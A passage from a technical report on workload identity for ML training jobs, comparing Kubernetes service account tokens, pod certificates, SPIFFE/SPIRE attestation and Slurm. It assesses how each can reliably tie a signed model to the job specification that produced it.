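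Kubernetes' *KEP-4317* (2023) describes the design of pod certificates, which reached alpha in version 1.34, beta in 1.35 and stable in 1.37. Bisi (2026), in *Kubernetes Security*, lists them among the year's stable security features. The feature is off by default in 1.35 and 1.36, and operators can't turn it off in 1.37.

The researcher requests a certificate through a projected volume, much like a token:

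```yaml
sources:
- podCertificate:
    signerName: signer.example.com/training
    keyType: ED25519
    maxExpirationSeconds: 86400
    credentialBundlePath: credentials.pem
    userAnnotations:
      example.com/spec-digest: "sha256:<digest>"
```

Once the pod has a node, the kubelet there generates a key pair of the requested type. It then creates a PodCertificateRequest, an object that asks the named signer for a certificate for this pod. The signer is a separate program that the cluster's operator installs. The request combines information from different places, and the API server doesn't check all of it:

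| Information in the request | Where it comes from | What the API server checks |
|---|---|---|
| Names and UIDs of the pod, service account and node | The kubelet | That they match a real pod on that node |
| Public key | The kubelet | That the requester has the private key |
| Signer and maximum lifetime | The pod's specification | That the lifetime is within the limits |
| User annotations | The pod's specification | Only their format and total size |

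NodeRestriction checks the request against the real pod. The request must come from the kubelet on the node it names, and the pod must be on that node, either waiting to start or already running. As with tokens, someone who takes over one node can't get certificates for pods on other nodes. Kubernetes' *Certificates and Certificate Signing Requests* adds the condition "if enabled", so operators should confirm that NodeRestriction is on.

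Nobody can change the contents of a pod certificate request after the kubelet creates it, so the signer can rely on the pod's UID staying the same while it handles the request. Kubernetes' designers considered adding the pod's details as labels on an existing type of certificate request, but created a new type because users can edit labels. The outcome also becomes permanent once the signer issues or refuses a certificate. The control plane automatically deletes old requests, so they don't serve as an archive.

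The signer then issues the certificate, denies the request or marks it as failed. There is no separate approval step where a person could review the request. The signer can also use information that isn't in the request, for example by fetching the pod and reading its annotations. If it issues the certificate, the kubelet writes the private key and certificate to a single file, and the pod can start. If it refuses, the pod doesn't start, and the Job controller may create a replacement, which has to make a new request.

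### What the certificate names, and for how long

The signer also decides what to put in the certificate. This is the biggest difference from tokens, whose claims are the same on every cluster. Kubernetes doesn't yet include its own signer. Its *PodCertificateRequest* reference documentation reserves a name for a signer whose certificates the API server would accept, but describes that signer as unimplemented.

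The announcement describes Tinycert, a small signer for people who want to experiment, as a starting point and not a full production system. One version issues certificates in the format of SPIFFE, a standard for naming workloads. These certificates identify the namespace and the service account. The signer receives the pod's UID but doesn't include it, so worker 17's certificate would be less specific than its ordinary token. A custom signer could add the pod's UID or even the specification digest.

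Taking that digest from the user annotations would be a mistake. The kubelet copies them from the pod's specification into the request's `unverifiedUserAnnotations` field. A colleague could submit a different job with the researcher's digest in `example.com/spec-digest`, and a signer that copied the value into a certificate would be certifying the colleague's claim. Under Kubernetes' guidance, signers should verify these values before using them and deny requests with annotations they don't recognise.

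Even an honest researcher would have trouble filling in the annotation. It is part of the Job's pod template, so writing the digest there changes the specification and therefore the digest, unless the canonicalization procedure leaves out that field. A signer that computes the digest from the Job itself avoids this circularity and doesn't have to trust a value the researcher supplies.

A certificate can last from 1 hour to 91 days, with 24 hours as the default maximum. Any signer built into Kubernetes is limited to 24 hours. The signer can choose a shorter lifetime than the pod requests, but not less than an hour, and it suggests when the kubelet should start renewing. KEP-4317 recommends 24-hour certificates renewed after 12 hours, so that pods can survive a control-plane outage of up to 12 hours. At that rate, each pod of the 21-day job would get about 42 certificates. The kubelet generates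 a new key and request for each one.

A 91-day certificate issued on day 1 would cover the whole job without renewal, but it would remain valid for 70 days after the job ended. The kubelet keeps the private key in memory and in the pod's volume, and an attacker who breaks into the pod or node can copy it. A service that checks only the certificate's signature and dates would accept the stolen key throughout those 70 days, even though the pod no longer exists. A short-lived certificate is safer, and the kubelet already handles renewals.

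### Testing both against the binding conditions

A token meets the naming condition only if a record links the pod's UID to d. The control plane has to write that record while the pod and the Job still exist. A later verifier also needs the UID, so the signing service has to copy it from the token into something that lasts. A pod certificate can meet the condition in the same way if the signer includes the UID, or directly if the signer includes d. A certificate that names only `research` and `trainer` fails, because the control plane can't trace the account to a single specification.

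Exclusivity depends on who else could obtain or use a credential for one of the job's pods:

| Possible misuse | Token | Pod certificate |
|---|---|---|
| A process inside the pod reads the file | Gets a usable token | Gets a usable key and certificate |
| A service that the job contacts keeps a copy | Can reuse the token until it expires | Can't use the certificate without the key |
| A user requests one through the API | Needs permission to create `serviceaccounts/token` | Needs permission to create certificate requests |
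| An attacker controls the node | Can get tokens for its pods | Can get certificates for its pods |

The third row matters for pod certificates because KEP-4317 allows a privileged user or program to create requests on behalf of other workloads. Either could generate a key pair and keep the private key without accessing the pod. Administrators can withhold the permissions in that row from tenants, along with the ability to open a shell or add a debugging container. They can't prevent code in the specification from reading the file, but they don't need to, because a verifier with the specification can examine that code. The remaining gap is software that is added to the pod but isn't in the specification, such as a sidecar added by a webhook.

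The link between a pod's UID and its specification stays fairly stable when someone edits a suspended Job, because the pods that start afterwards have new UIDs. If the edit lowers the GPU count from 8 to 4, a careful record can link the old UIDs to the original specification and the new ones to the edited specification.

The harder case is a change to a pod that keeps running. If someone replaces a container's image on day 12, the pod's UID stays the same and the kubelet continues to renew the token. The claims in the new tokens differ from the old ones only in the times and the token ID. They don't include the counter that Kubernetes increases when a pod's image changes, so an outside verifier can't tell a token issued before the change from one issued after it.

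Pod certificates let the platform respond to a changed pod, because every renewal goes back to the signer. A custom signer could fetch the pod each time, compare its images and containers with the Job's template, and deny the request if they no longer match. The pod could still use its existing certificate until it expired, so a job with one-hour certificates would lose its identity at most an hour after the change. A job with a 91-day certificate might finish before any renewal, so the signer might never check for the change.

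## SPIFFE and SPIRE: identity from observed properties of a process

Someone would have to write a custom signer for pod certificates that inspects each pod before certifying it. SPIRE, an open-source identity system, already works in much the same way. When a process requests an identity, SPIRE looks up its namespace, service account, container image and owning Job, and compares them with an administrator's rules. A rule can be narrow enough to cover a single job, but its reliability depends on which properties it uses, because tenants can set some of them.

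### Names and the documents that prove them

SPIRE implements SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for naming workloads. A SPIFFE ID is an address such as `spiffe://example.com/research/finetune`, where `example.com` is the trust domain. A trust domain can represent an organisation, a department or an environment that runs its own SPIFFE infrastructure, and verifiers check every identity in it against the same root keys. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) recommends separate trust domains for environments with different security practices, such as staging and production. A training cluster that signs models would be a good candidate for its own trust domain.

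The rest of the address is a path that the administrator chooses. SPIRE doesn't check that the path describes the workload accurately, so `spiffe://example.com/job-4821` could belong to one job or to every pod in the cluster, depending on the rule that assigns it.

A workload proves its SPIFFE ID with a signed document called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document). There are three kinds:

| | X.509-SVID | JWT-SVID | WIT-SVID |
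|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Certificate | Token | Token |
| Contains the workload's public key | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone with only a copy can use it | No | Yes, until it expires | No |
| Names the intended recipient | No | Yes | No |
| Typical lifetime | Minutes to hours | Seconds to a few minutes | Minutes to hours |

The newest SVID format, the WIT-SVID, is based on work by WIMSE, a workload identity working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026), still a draft, defines a Workload Identity Token that ties a public key to a workload's name. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* adopts this format and requires the name to be a SPIFFE ID. A workload must prove that it has the matching private key each time it presents the token, and the recipient must reject the token without that proof.

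That requirement makes a stolen WIT-SVID useless by itself, but it also rules out using one with services that expect an ordinary OIDC token. The specification advises against giving a WIT-SVID an issuer address that works with OIDC discovery, so that no such service accepts it by mistake. A job therefore needs a JWT-SVID to present a SPIFFE identity as an OIDC token.

Issuers may add their own claims to a WIT-SVID, such as a specification digest, but verifiers are supposed to ignore claims they don't recognise. An agent may give the same WIT-SVID to two instances of a workload on one node, in which case the token's ID doesn't show which instance used it. SPIRE's support for WIT-SVIDs is experimental and off by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*.

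### How an agent proves which machine it is on

SPIRE has a central server and an agent on every node. The server holds the signing keys and the rules, while the agents deal with workloads. An agent first has to prove to the server which machine it is running on, a step called node attestation. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes several kinds of proof:

| Proof | Who vouches for the machine | SPIRE plugin |
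|---|---|---|
| A signed identity document from a cloud provider | Amazon, Google or Microsoft | `aws_iid`, `gcp_iit`, `azure_imds` |
| A projected service account token | The Kubernetes control plane | `k8s_psat` |
| A private key in a TPM, a security chip in the machine | Whoever issued a certificate for the key | `tpm_devid` |

On Amazon's cloud, for example, the agent fetches the machine's identity document and sends it to the server, which checks it with Amazon. The server can then get more details from Amazon, such as the machine's tags, and store them as properties of the node. Finally, the server gives the agent its own SPIFFE ID and SVID, which the agent uses for all later contact with the server.

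If this proof relies on a service account token, a tenant who can run pods in the agent's namespace under the agent's account could pose as an agent, so administrators have to keep tenants out of that namespace. A TPM ties the proof to hardware, but in this use it shows only which machine the agent is on, not whether the agent's software is intact.

The server then sends the agent the rules, called registration entries, that apply to its node. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, an entry contains a SPIFFE ID, one or more properties that a workload must have, and a parent ID that identifies which agents may issue the identity. The parent can be one agent or a node alias, which is a shared name for a group of nodes. The 21-day job needs an alias covering every node where its pods or their replacements might run, such as `spiffe://example.com/gpu-nodes`.

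### How the agent identifies a process

When a process wants an identity, the agent works out what the process is. This is workload attestation, and for a pod of the training job it works as follows:

1. The process connects to the Workload API, a local socket that the agent provides. It needs no password or token.
2. The agent gets the caller's process ID from the node's operating system.
3. The agent's Kubernetes plugin uses the process ID to find the container and pod that the process belongs to. It then asks the kubelet for the pod's details.
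4. The plugin turns those details into selectors, which are short statements such as `k8s:ns:research`. Another plugin adds selectors for the Unix user and group.
5. The agent compares the selectors with its registration entries and returns an SVID for a match.

SPIRE has plugins for other environments too, including Docker and Slurm, a job scheduler common on research clusters.

The answer in step 3 is reliable only if it comes from the kubelet. Vega noted in 2020 that the agent, as then configured for Kubernetes, didn't verify the kubelet's identity, and suggested turning on verification where the Kubernetes distribution supports it. Administrators can confirm that `skip_kubelet_verification` is set to `false`.

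The pod has to mount the socket to reach it, so the job specification needs another volume. Istio, a project for managing traffic between services, recommends mounting the socket through a storage driver made for SPIFFE, because mounting a directory directly from the node is a larger security risk.

Some environments deliver SVIDs as files instead of through the Workload API. The August 2026 roadmap of SPIFFE (2026) includes a standard way to do this among its plans for the following 12 months, and it lists Kubernetes pod certificates as a related development. File delivery is simpler for the training program, but any process that can read the file gets the credential, whereas the Workload API checks each process that connects.

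### The selectors for one worker

Unit 42, the security research group of Palo Alto Networks, published the full list of selectors that SPIRE produced for a small client pod in 2026. The equivalent list for worker 17 of the 21-day job would be:

```
k8s:ns:research
k8s:sa:trainer
k8s:node-name:gpu-node-203
k8s:pod-uid:5c29f7ae-91b4-4de3-a860-7f3d2b8c1e45
k8s:pod-name:finetune-17-x7k2p
k8s:pod-image-count:1
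k8s:pod-init-image-count:0
k8s:pod-image:registry.example.com/finetune:v3
k8s:pod-image:registry.example.com/finetune@sha256:<image digest>
k8s:pod-label:batch.kubernetes.io/job-name:finetune
k8s:pod-label:batch.kubernetes.io/controller-uid:<Job UID>
k8s:pod-label:batch.kubernetes.io/job-completion-index:17
k8s:pod-label:job-name:finetune
k8s:pod-label:controller-uid:<Job UID>
k8s:pod-owner:Job:finetune
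k8s:pod-owner-uid:Job:<Job UID>
k8s:container-name:worker
k8s:container-image:registry.example.com/finetune:v3
k8s:container-image:registry.example.com/finetune@sha256:<image digest>
unix:uid:1000
unix:gid:1000
unix:supplementary_gid:1000
```

The list is much more detailed than the claims in a service account token. It includes the digest of the image that the container is running, even though the specification gives only the tag `v3`. The two count selectors would also reveal a sidecar added by a webhook, because `pod-image-count` would then be 2.

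But the list doesn't cover the command, its arguments, the environment variables, the volumes or the number of GPUs. If a colleague runs the same image with a different script from a ConfigMap, the image selectors are identical. SPIRE can also produce a selector from the path of a process's executable, but for `python /workspace/train.py` that is the path of the Python interpreter, whichever script it runs. Only the selectors that identify the Job can be used to find the rest of the specification.

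### Three entries, from loose to strict

Let O be the set of selectors that the agent observes for a process, and E the set in a registration entry. The process can obtain the entry's SPIFFE ID if

E ⊆ O

A process must have every selector in an entry to match it, but can have others as well. Adding a selector to an entry can only reduce the number of processes that match.

The loosest useful entry for the training job, the account entry, requires only the namespace and service account. A stricter one, the image entry, also requires the image digest. The strictest, the job entry, adds the UID of the owning Job:

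```
spire-server entry create \
  -parentID spiffe://example.com/gpu-nodes \
  -spiffeID spiffe://example.com/research/finetune \
  -selector k8s:ns:research \
  -selector k8s:sa:trainer \
  -selector k8s:container-image:registry.example.com/finetune@sha256:<image digest> \
  -selector k8s:pod-owner-uid:Job:<Job UID>
```

These entries admit different processes:

| Process | Account entry | Image entry | Job entry |
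|---|---|---|---|
| A worker of the 21-day job | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A colleague's job under `trainer` with another image | Yes | No | No |
| A colleague's job with the same image and another command | Yes | Yes | No |
| A replacement worker that downloaded a new image after someone moved the tag | Yes | No | No |
| A shell that someone opens in one of the workers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A colleague's pod with the same image and a hand-written owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |

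The account entry adds little to an ordinary Kubernetes token. The image entry is an improvement because it detects a moved tag, which the specification digest does not. It should use `container-image` because that selector describes the container making the request. `pod-image` matches if any container in the pod has the right image, so a process in a different container could qualify.

The job entry admits only pods that belong to one Job, but the last row of the table shows a problem with relying on it for binding.

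### Who can set a pod's owner

SPIRE takes the owner selectors from `ownerReferences`, a field in the pod's metadata. When the Job controller creates a pod, Kubernetes fills in the field with the Job's name and UID. But users can also set it by hand, according to Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents*.

Kubernetes does restrict one part of an owner reference, the optional `blockOwnerDeletion` setting, which lets a pod delay the deletion of its owner. According to the Kubernetes reference documentation, a user needs permission to delete the owner in order to set it. The setting defaults to false, so a colleague who can create pods in `research` can leave it out and name the researcher's Job as the owner without any permission over that Job. The Job's UID isn't secret either, since anyone who can read the Job can see it.

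The owner must be in the same namespace as the pod, because Kubernetes treats an owner in another namespace as absent and may delete the pod. An owner selector can therefore distinguish the jobs of honest colleagues, but the security boundary is still the namespace. The labels in the list have the same weakness, because anyone who creates a pod can choose its labels.

Administrators can make the owner selectors trustworthy with an admission rule that rejects any pod that lists a Job as its owner unless the request comes from the Job controller. The rule also has to cover later edits to the owner field. The job entry then excludes the colleague's pod.

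Another option is `pod-uid`, which Kubernetes assigns and tenants can't choose. A trusted program in the control plane would compare each new pod with the Job's template and create an entry for it only if they matched. This would also catch changes that webhooks make to individual pods, which an owner selector doesn't detect. The training job would need 64 entries at the start and another for each replacement pod.

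Switching to a different SPIFFE implementation doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. SPIRL, a commercial implementation, collects a pod's owner and owner UID and takes both from the same field, according to its *Kubernetes Workload Attestor* documentation. If a pod has several owners, SPIRL uses the last one listed.

### Checking who signed the image

An entry that requires an image digest needs an update after every build. Some SPIFFE implementations can check the image's signature instead. SPIRE's Kubernetes plugin has had settings for this since version 1.6.0, according to its package documentation on pkg.go.dev. They include the signers to allow, the address of Rekor (Sigstore's public log of signatures) and a list of images to skip. The skip list has to stay short for the check to be useful for training jobs.

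In SPIRL's version of this check, the administrator lists the identities whose signatures count, for example the organisation's release workflow on GitHub. When a process requests an SVID, the agent looks for a signature on the image and, by default, also requires signed provenance for it. If both are valid, the agent adds the signer and other details to the workload's properties, and a policy can then require a particular signer.

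If the check fails for any reason, including a network fault, SPIRL still attests the workload but leaves out the signature properties, so that an outage at Rekor can't stop every workload from getting an identity. A policy for signing models therefore has to require those properties. The policy also has to tolerate some delay, because SPIRL caches a successful check for five minutes and may still accept a signer for that long after an administrator removes them from the list.

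Teleport's *Sigstore Workload Attestation* describes a different way to divide the work. A program near the workload collects the signatures for the running image's digest, and a central service checks them against its policies when it receives an SVID request.

For the training job, a signature requirement is looser than a digest. It would admit every image the release workflow has signed, including old versions of `finetune` with known faults, and it does not restrict the command. It works best in a standing entry for a whole team, with the digest reserved for entries that cover one job.

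### What an entry for every job costs

SPIRE gives an identity only to a process that matches an entry, so someone has to create the entry before the job needs it. The Job's UID doesn't exist until Kubernetes stores the Job, so the researcher can't put it in an entry beforehand. A platform could accept the Job as suspended, create the entry and then let the Job start, which would fit well with a queue controller.

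Agents synchronise with the server every 5 seconds by default, so a pod that starts immediately may request an identity before its agent has received the entry. If the server is unreachable, the agent waits longer between attempts, up to 4 minutes. These delays won't affect a job that signs only on day 21, but they might affect a short test job, so the signing code should retry.

A JobSet needs an entry for each of its Jobs. If the JobSet controller recreates the Jobs after a failure, they have new UIDs, and the old entries no longer match. Selecting by the Job's name would avoid this, but a later Job could reuse the name.

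Workload registration can be automated. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Controller Manager* describes a Kubernetes controller that registers workloads according to an administrator's rules for which workloads get SPIFFE IDs and what format the IDs take. Tekton plans to have its own controller create entries in SPIRE but marks that support as not yet functional. Any such program can create identities, so it has to belong to the control plane.

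Entries also use resources on every node that the parent covers, because each agent requests an SVID for every entry it receives and caches it. Vega gives one hour as the default lifetime of an X.509-SVID. If an agent renews each one halfway through, it does so 48 times a day, or about 1,000 times in 21 days. If `gpu-nodes` covers 200 nodes, a job that needs to sign one model results in about 200,000 certificates.

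The cache holds about 1,000 X.509-SVIDs by default. A cluster that runs 50 jobs a day and never removes their entries would reach that number in 20 days, before the training job finished. Administrators can raise the limit, but deleting each entry when its job ends is better, since it also stops SPIRE from issuing new SVIDs under the old name. An SVID that a process already has remains valid until it expires, because SPIFFE has no standard way to announce a revocation.

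### Which binding conditions SPIRE can meet

SPIRE can meet the naming condition only through the SPIFFE ID. The agent observes the image digest, the pod's UID and its owner, but doesn't put them in the SVID. A verifier who receives `spiffe://example.com/research/finetune` can't tell whether it came from the account entry or the job entry. If several entries share a SPIFFE ID, a workload only has to match the least restrictive one to get it.

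An administrator could put the Job's UID in the path, as in `spiffe://example.com/job/<Job UID>`, so that a verifier can trace it to the specification digest through the control plane's signed record. That record should also list every entry that has ever issued the SPIFFE ID, with its selectors and dates. SPIRL can copy observed properties, including the UIDs of the pod and its owner, into the SPIFFE ID or into extra claims in a token. This avoids the risk of someone entering the wrong UID by hand, but the verifier still needs the record that links the UID to the specification.

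Exclusivity requires a job entry with a protected owner field, or an entry for each approved pod. Even then, tenants must not be able to open a shell in a worker. Exclusivity also depends on which programs may request identities for other workloads. SPIRE's Delegated Identity API lets an approved program supply a list of selectors and receive every matching SVID, with no further check by the agent. The newer, experimental Broker API is safer in this respect because the approved program only identifies a workload, and the agent determines the selectors.

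According to Unit 42, anyone with root access to a node can obtain the identities of the workloads on it. If a node is compromised, administrators should therefore assume that every identity its agent may issue is compromised too. Node aliases that cover fewer nodes limit how many jobs are affected, and reserving a group of nodes for signed training jobs keeps other tenants' pods off those nodes.

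SPIRE provides better stability than a Kubernetes token when someone replaces a worker's image during a job. If this happens on day 12, the container restarts and the new process has to go through workload attestation again. The agent doesn't issue it an SVID because its image digest no longer matches the image entry or the job entry. An SVID issued before the change could still be used for up to an hour if the old process saved its key somewhere.

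Other changes don't affect the selectors. When someone suspends the Job and lowers the GPU count, the Job's UID and the image digest stay the same, so the new pods still match the old entry. The platform would have to delete the entry when the Job changes and create another with a new SPIFFE ID. Editing a ConfigMap or dataset doesn't change the selectors either, so the job still needs to check the hashes of its inputs.

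Refusing to issue an SVID also doesn't stop a pod from running. A replacement worker with the wrong image gets no SVID on day 15, but it can still join the training, and on day 21 a different worker with the right image can sign the result. The job's identity would be correct for the process that signed, but it would give no evidence about the other 63 workers. To prevent this, the workers could use their X.509-SVIDs to authenticate each other and refuse to train with any worker that doesn't have the job's SPIFFE ID.

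## Identities for jobs run under Slurm

SPIRE's most useful selectors for a training job, such as the image digest and the owning Job, come from Kubernetes. Many training clusters instead use Slurm, an open-source scheduler from supercomputing. Slurm manages most of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and most AI training workloads, according to *Slinky*, a presentation by its developers at SchedMD (Malinowski, Mutschelknaus and colleagues, 2025). Slurm gives each job a number and runs it as a Unix user, but it doesn't give the job a credential that an outsider can check.

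### A script, a user and a number

*Architecture of the Slurm Workload Manager* (Jette and Wickberg, 2023) describes Slurm's three functions: allocating nodes to a job for a period of time, starting and monitoring the work on them, and managing the queue. A central program called the controller makes the decisions, and a program called `slurmd` on each node carries them out.

The researcher submits a batch script, which is a shell script with the job's options written as comments at the top. For the 21-day job it could be:

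```bash
#!/bin/bash
#SBATCH --job-name=finetune
#SBATCH --nodes=64
#SBATCH --ntasks-per-node=1
#SBATCH --gpus-per-node=8
#SBATCH --time=21-00:00:00
srun python /home/alice/finetune/train.py
```

Slurm runs the script on the first of the 64 nodes, and the `srun` line starts one copy of `train.py` on every node. All of these processes run as the researcher's Unix user, `alice`, with the same file access the researcher would have when logged in to the nodes.

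| | Kubernetes | Slurm |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted document | A Job object | A batch script and its options |
| Usual source of the code | A container image | A shared file system or a container image |
| Account the job runs under | A service account, often shared | The submitter's Unix user |
| Platform's name for the job | A random unique ID | A number, such as 4821 |
| Credential for the running job | A token or pod certificate | None that outside services can check |

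Unlike the service account `trainer`, the Unix user `alice` shows whose job it was, because a colleague on the same project can't run jobs as `alice`. But it doesn't distinguish the 21-day job from anything else the researcher ran.

### Tokens for the person who submits

Slurm usually uses a service called MUNGE to identify who is making a request. GSI's *Slurm* (2015) explains that MUNGE creates and checks credentials containing a process's user and group IDs, and that the machines in a cluster share one secret key. Someone with root access to one node can therefore create a credential for any user on the cluster. In Kubernetes, NodeRestriction limits someone with the same access to the pods on that node.

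The controller also signs a credential for each job step, a piece of work started inside a job. SchedMD's *Slurm Cryptographic Plugin Programmer Guide* describes how `srun` passes this credential to the nodes, where `slurmd` confirms that it came from the controller. The credential shows that Slurm authorised the step, but only Slurm's own programs use it.

Slurm can issue JSON Web Tokens too, as SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* explains. They contain much less than a Kubernetes token:

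```jsonc
{
  "iat": 1793145600,   // time of issue
  "exp": 1793147400,   // expiry, 30 minutes later by default
  "sun": "alice"       // Slurm user name
}
```

The researcher uses this token to submit the job, so it can't contain the job's number, which doesn't exist yet. The token also has no issuer or audience. Slurm signs it with HS256, which uses the same secret key for signing and checking. A service such as Sigstore would need that key to check the token, and could then forge a token for any user. SchedMD equates the power to create these tokens with root access to the cluster.

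A site can avoid sharing the secret by connecting Slurm to an external login system. Slurm can accept tokens signed with a private key by a system such as Keycloak, although it can't create such tokens itself. Alternatively, a proxy can check users' logins and pass their requests to Slurm. With a proxy, the login system is "no longer involved" once the job is in the queue, and the proxy doesn't pass the user's token to the job. From then on, the job has only the permissions of its Unix user.

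A token can still end up in a job by accident. Slurm's commands read it from an environment variable, `SLURM_JWT`, and `sbatch`, the command that submits a script, normally copies the user's environment into the job. SchedMD's Keycloak example has the job delete the variable first. A token left in the 21-day job would normally have expired by day 21, so it wouldn't help the job sign its model.

### SPIRE's attestor for Slurm

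SPIRE can give a Slurm job the credential that Slurm itself doesn't provide. SPIFFE lists a built-in `slurm` workload attestor that produces "selectors based on Slurm job information". It is a recent addition that probably arrived after SPIRE 1.15.1, since the release notes for that version and for 1.15.0 (May 2026) don't mention it. The configuration reference doesn't name the selectors, so administrators should run a test job to see which ones their version produces before writing registration entries.

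The attestor can reliably work out which job a process belongs to by using Linux control groups, which are sets of processes that the operating system tracks and limits together. SchedMD's *Control Group v2 plugin* describes how Slurm uses these groups to constrain each job's resources. A comment in SchedMD's source code shows a separate group for every job on a node, with a name of the form `job_x`. An agent that knows a caller's process ID can look up its group through the operating system and read the job number from the group's name. An ordinary user can't move a process into another user's job.

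Slurm also puts the job number in an environment variable, but an attestor shouldn't trust that copy, because a program can change its own environment. Options that users set when submitting a job also need checking. For example, Slurm can attach a security context to a job, which is a label used by the Linux access-control system SELinux. SchedMD warns that users can alter this value, so a plugin in the controller has to check it. A specification digest that the researcher typed into a job's comment field would need the same check.

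Like a Kubernetes Job's UID, the job number doesn't exist until the researcher submits the job, so the platform would have to hold the job while creating the registration entry.

### Can a job number stand in for the script?

When the researcher submits the job, `sbatch` sends a copy of the batch script to the controller. Editing the original file afterwards doesn't change that copy, and tenants can't edit the controller's files. A job number can therefore meet the naming condition if the platform keeps a lasting record that links the number to the script and its options. Slurm discards the controller's copy after the job ends, but administrators can have Slurm store scripts in its accounting database, which keeps them longer. The record should also name the cluster, because job numbers are unique only within one cluster and eventually start again.

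The options can change after submission. For example, `scontrol`, Slurm's administration command, can update a job's number of CPUs per task, and SchedMD's *Changes in Slurm 23.11.11* includes a fix for a bug that let it accept invalid values. Slurm can run a site's own code both when a job is submitted and when it is modified, and SchedMD's notes for version 26.05 refer to a separate function for each. A platform could compute the digest in the submission function, then either reject changes or compute a new digest in the modification function.

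The larger problem is that the script contains little of the code that the job runs. In the example above, its one command runs `train.py` from the researcher's home directory, and the researcher can edit that file at any time without changing the stored script. A container image identified by its digest would pin the code, as it does in Kubernetes, but only if the batch script uses one.

Restarts make this worse because, when a node fails, Slurm can requeue a batch job and rerun its script from the beginning under the same job number. SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 25.11* describes a new mode that does this automatically, gives the job the highest priority and keeps other work off its previous nodes. At the failure rate assumed earlier, the 21-day job would restart once or twice. If the researcher edits `train.py` on day 10 and a node fails on day 12, all 64 workers resume from the checkpoint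 with the new code, but the job number is still 4821.

Exclusivity fails too. SchedMD's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a Slurm job as "just a resource allocation" in which users can run many steps. The researcher can add one that isn't in the script:

```bash
srun --jobid=4821 --overlap python sign_other_model.py
```

This process belongs to job 4821 and runs as `alice`, so it would match a registration entry that required both. The job number is a good defence against colleagues, who can't start such a process from their own accounts, but a poor one against the researcher, who is best placed to pass off another model as the job's result. The number can identify the allocation and its owner, but it can't replace the specification unless the platform also controls the code and the job steps.

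### HPE Cray: identities for services on a node

HPE's Cray supercomputers use SPIRE for the system's own services. HPE's *Enable Spire XName Validation Error* includes a full configuration file with SPIFFE IDs such as:

```
spiffe://shasta/compute/XNAME/workload/heartbeat
```

`XNAME` is a placeholder for the hardware name of a node, and the last part names a service. The other services include a configuration reporter and one called `wlm`, a common abbreviation for workload manager. Every entry requires a process to run as root, in the root group, from a particular path.

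A training process running as `alice` can't match any of these entries. The `wlm` identity would be the same for every job on the node, so a signature under it could show at most that the node's workload-management service had signed. A service like that could sign records about jobs for the platform, but each record would have to include the job number and script digest.

In the same configuration, JWT-SVIDs for one service, `ckdump`, last 864,000 seconds (10 days) instead of the usual few minutes at most. Central configuration is also a risk to availability. In versions 1.6.0 and 1.6.1 of HPE's management software, turning on validation of hardware names exposed a formatting error in the configuration file, which stopped the registration servers from giving tokens to workloads trying to join. HPE fixed the problem in version 1.6.2.

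### HPCS: data keys for a user on a node

Researchers' own jobs get identities in HPCS, a project by HPE and CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts the supercomputer LUMI. CSC's *HPCS High Performance Computing Secured* describes a system, still in development, that connects SPIRE to Vault, a program for storing secrets:

1. The researcher encrypts a container image and a dataset, and specifies which Unix user may read them and on which nodes.
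2. The HPCS server creates the matching SPIRE identities and Vault access rules.
3. The researcher submits a Slurm job to one of those nodes.
4. The job gets an SVID, uses it to log in to Vault, and receives the keys to decrypt the image and data.

The identity therefore represents a user on a set of nodes. It doesn't include the job number or the script, so another job by the same user on the same nodes could get the same keys. HPCS can run the researcher's own verification scripts before and after the main program, and these could check input hashes and sign the output. But the scripts are files on shared storage, and the identity doesn't cover their contents.

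CSC notes that LUMI has no TPMs available for this purpose, so HPCS attests nodes there through a "dummy endpoint" that gives join tokens to anyone. A join token is a one-time password that lets a SPIRE agent register with the server. Someone could use one to register an agent on their own machine and control which Unix user the agent detected, which would defeat both the node and user restrictions. The project suggests TPMs for other sites. It also lists Slurm as a possible source of proof about nodes, but it hasn't built that option because it would first have to establish that Slurm's information is trustworthy.

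HPCS can also identify a client program on the researcher's machine by the SHA-256 hash of its executable, one of the selectors in SPIFFE's Unix attestor. If the program is a Python script, the hash identifies only the interpreter, as SPIRE's path selector does, so the project suggests compiling the script into an executable with its own hash.

With a narrower identity, the same design could help attest training. If Vault released a dataset's key only to an identity bound to one specification, jobs with other specifications couldn't read the data unless someone leaked the key or a decrypted copy. The link between the job and its data would then depend on access control as well as what the job reported.

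### One job under two schedulers

Some organisations want to use Kubernetes' software and Slurm's scheduling on the same machines. SchedMD's *Slurm Bridge* describes a program that lets Slurm choose the nodes for Kubernetes workloads. If the researcher submits the 21-day job as a Kubernetes Job, the bridge translates its resource requirements into a placeholder Slurm job. Slurm allocates nodes to the placeholder, the bridge assigns the pods to those nodes, and the kubelet starts them as usual.

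Slurm decides where the job runs, and SchedMD's *Slinky Slurm Bridge*, an earlier design presentation, calls Slurm the "source of truth" for nodes that both systems share. But Kubernetes holds the authoritative specification, because the kubelet starts containers from the pod object, not from Slurm's placeholder job. A digest of the placeholder would leave out the command and image that determine the model, so the platform should hash the admitted Kubernetes Job. SPIRE should use its Kubernetes selectors, because the Slurm attestor may not recognise pods that `slurmd` didn't start.

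The Kubernetes and Slurm records still need a reliable link. SchedMD's *User Management in Slurm-bridge* shows annotations on the Kubernetes object that set the placeholder's user, account and job name. In one example, a Kyverno policy copies the object's name into the job-name annotation, but only if the user hasn't already set it. A researcher could therefore give the placeholder the name of a different job. A safer record would pair the Kubernetes Job's unique ID with the Slurm job number, and the control plane would have to write that record.

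The bridge gives each pod a whole node, which keeps other bridge workloads off the machine while the pod runs. That makes a node identity more useful than usual, though it still doesn't identify a specification. The bridge's own credential also needs protection, because the installation instructions create a non-expiring Slurm token for the user `slurm` and store it in a Kubernetes Secret. On a cluster where `slurm` is the administrative account, anyone who can read that Secret can control the scheduler.

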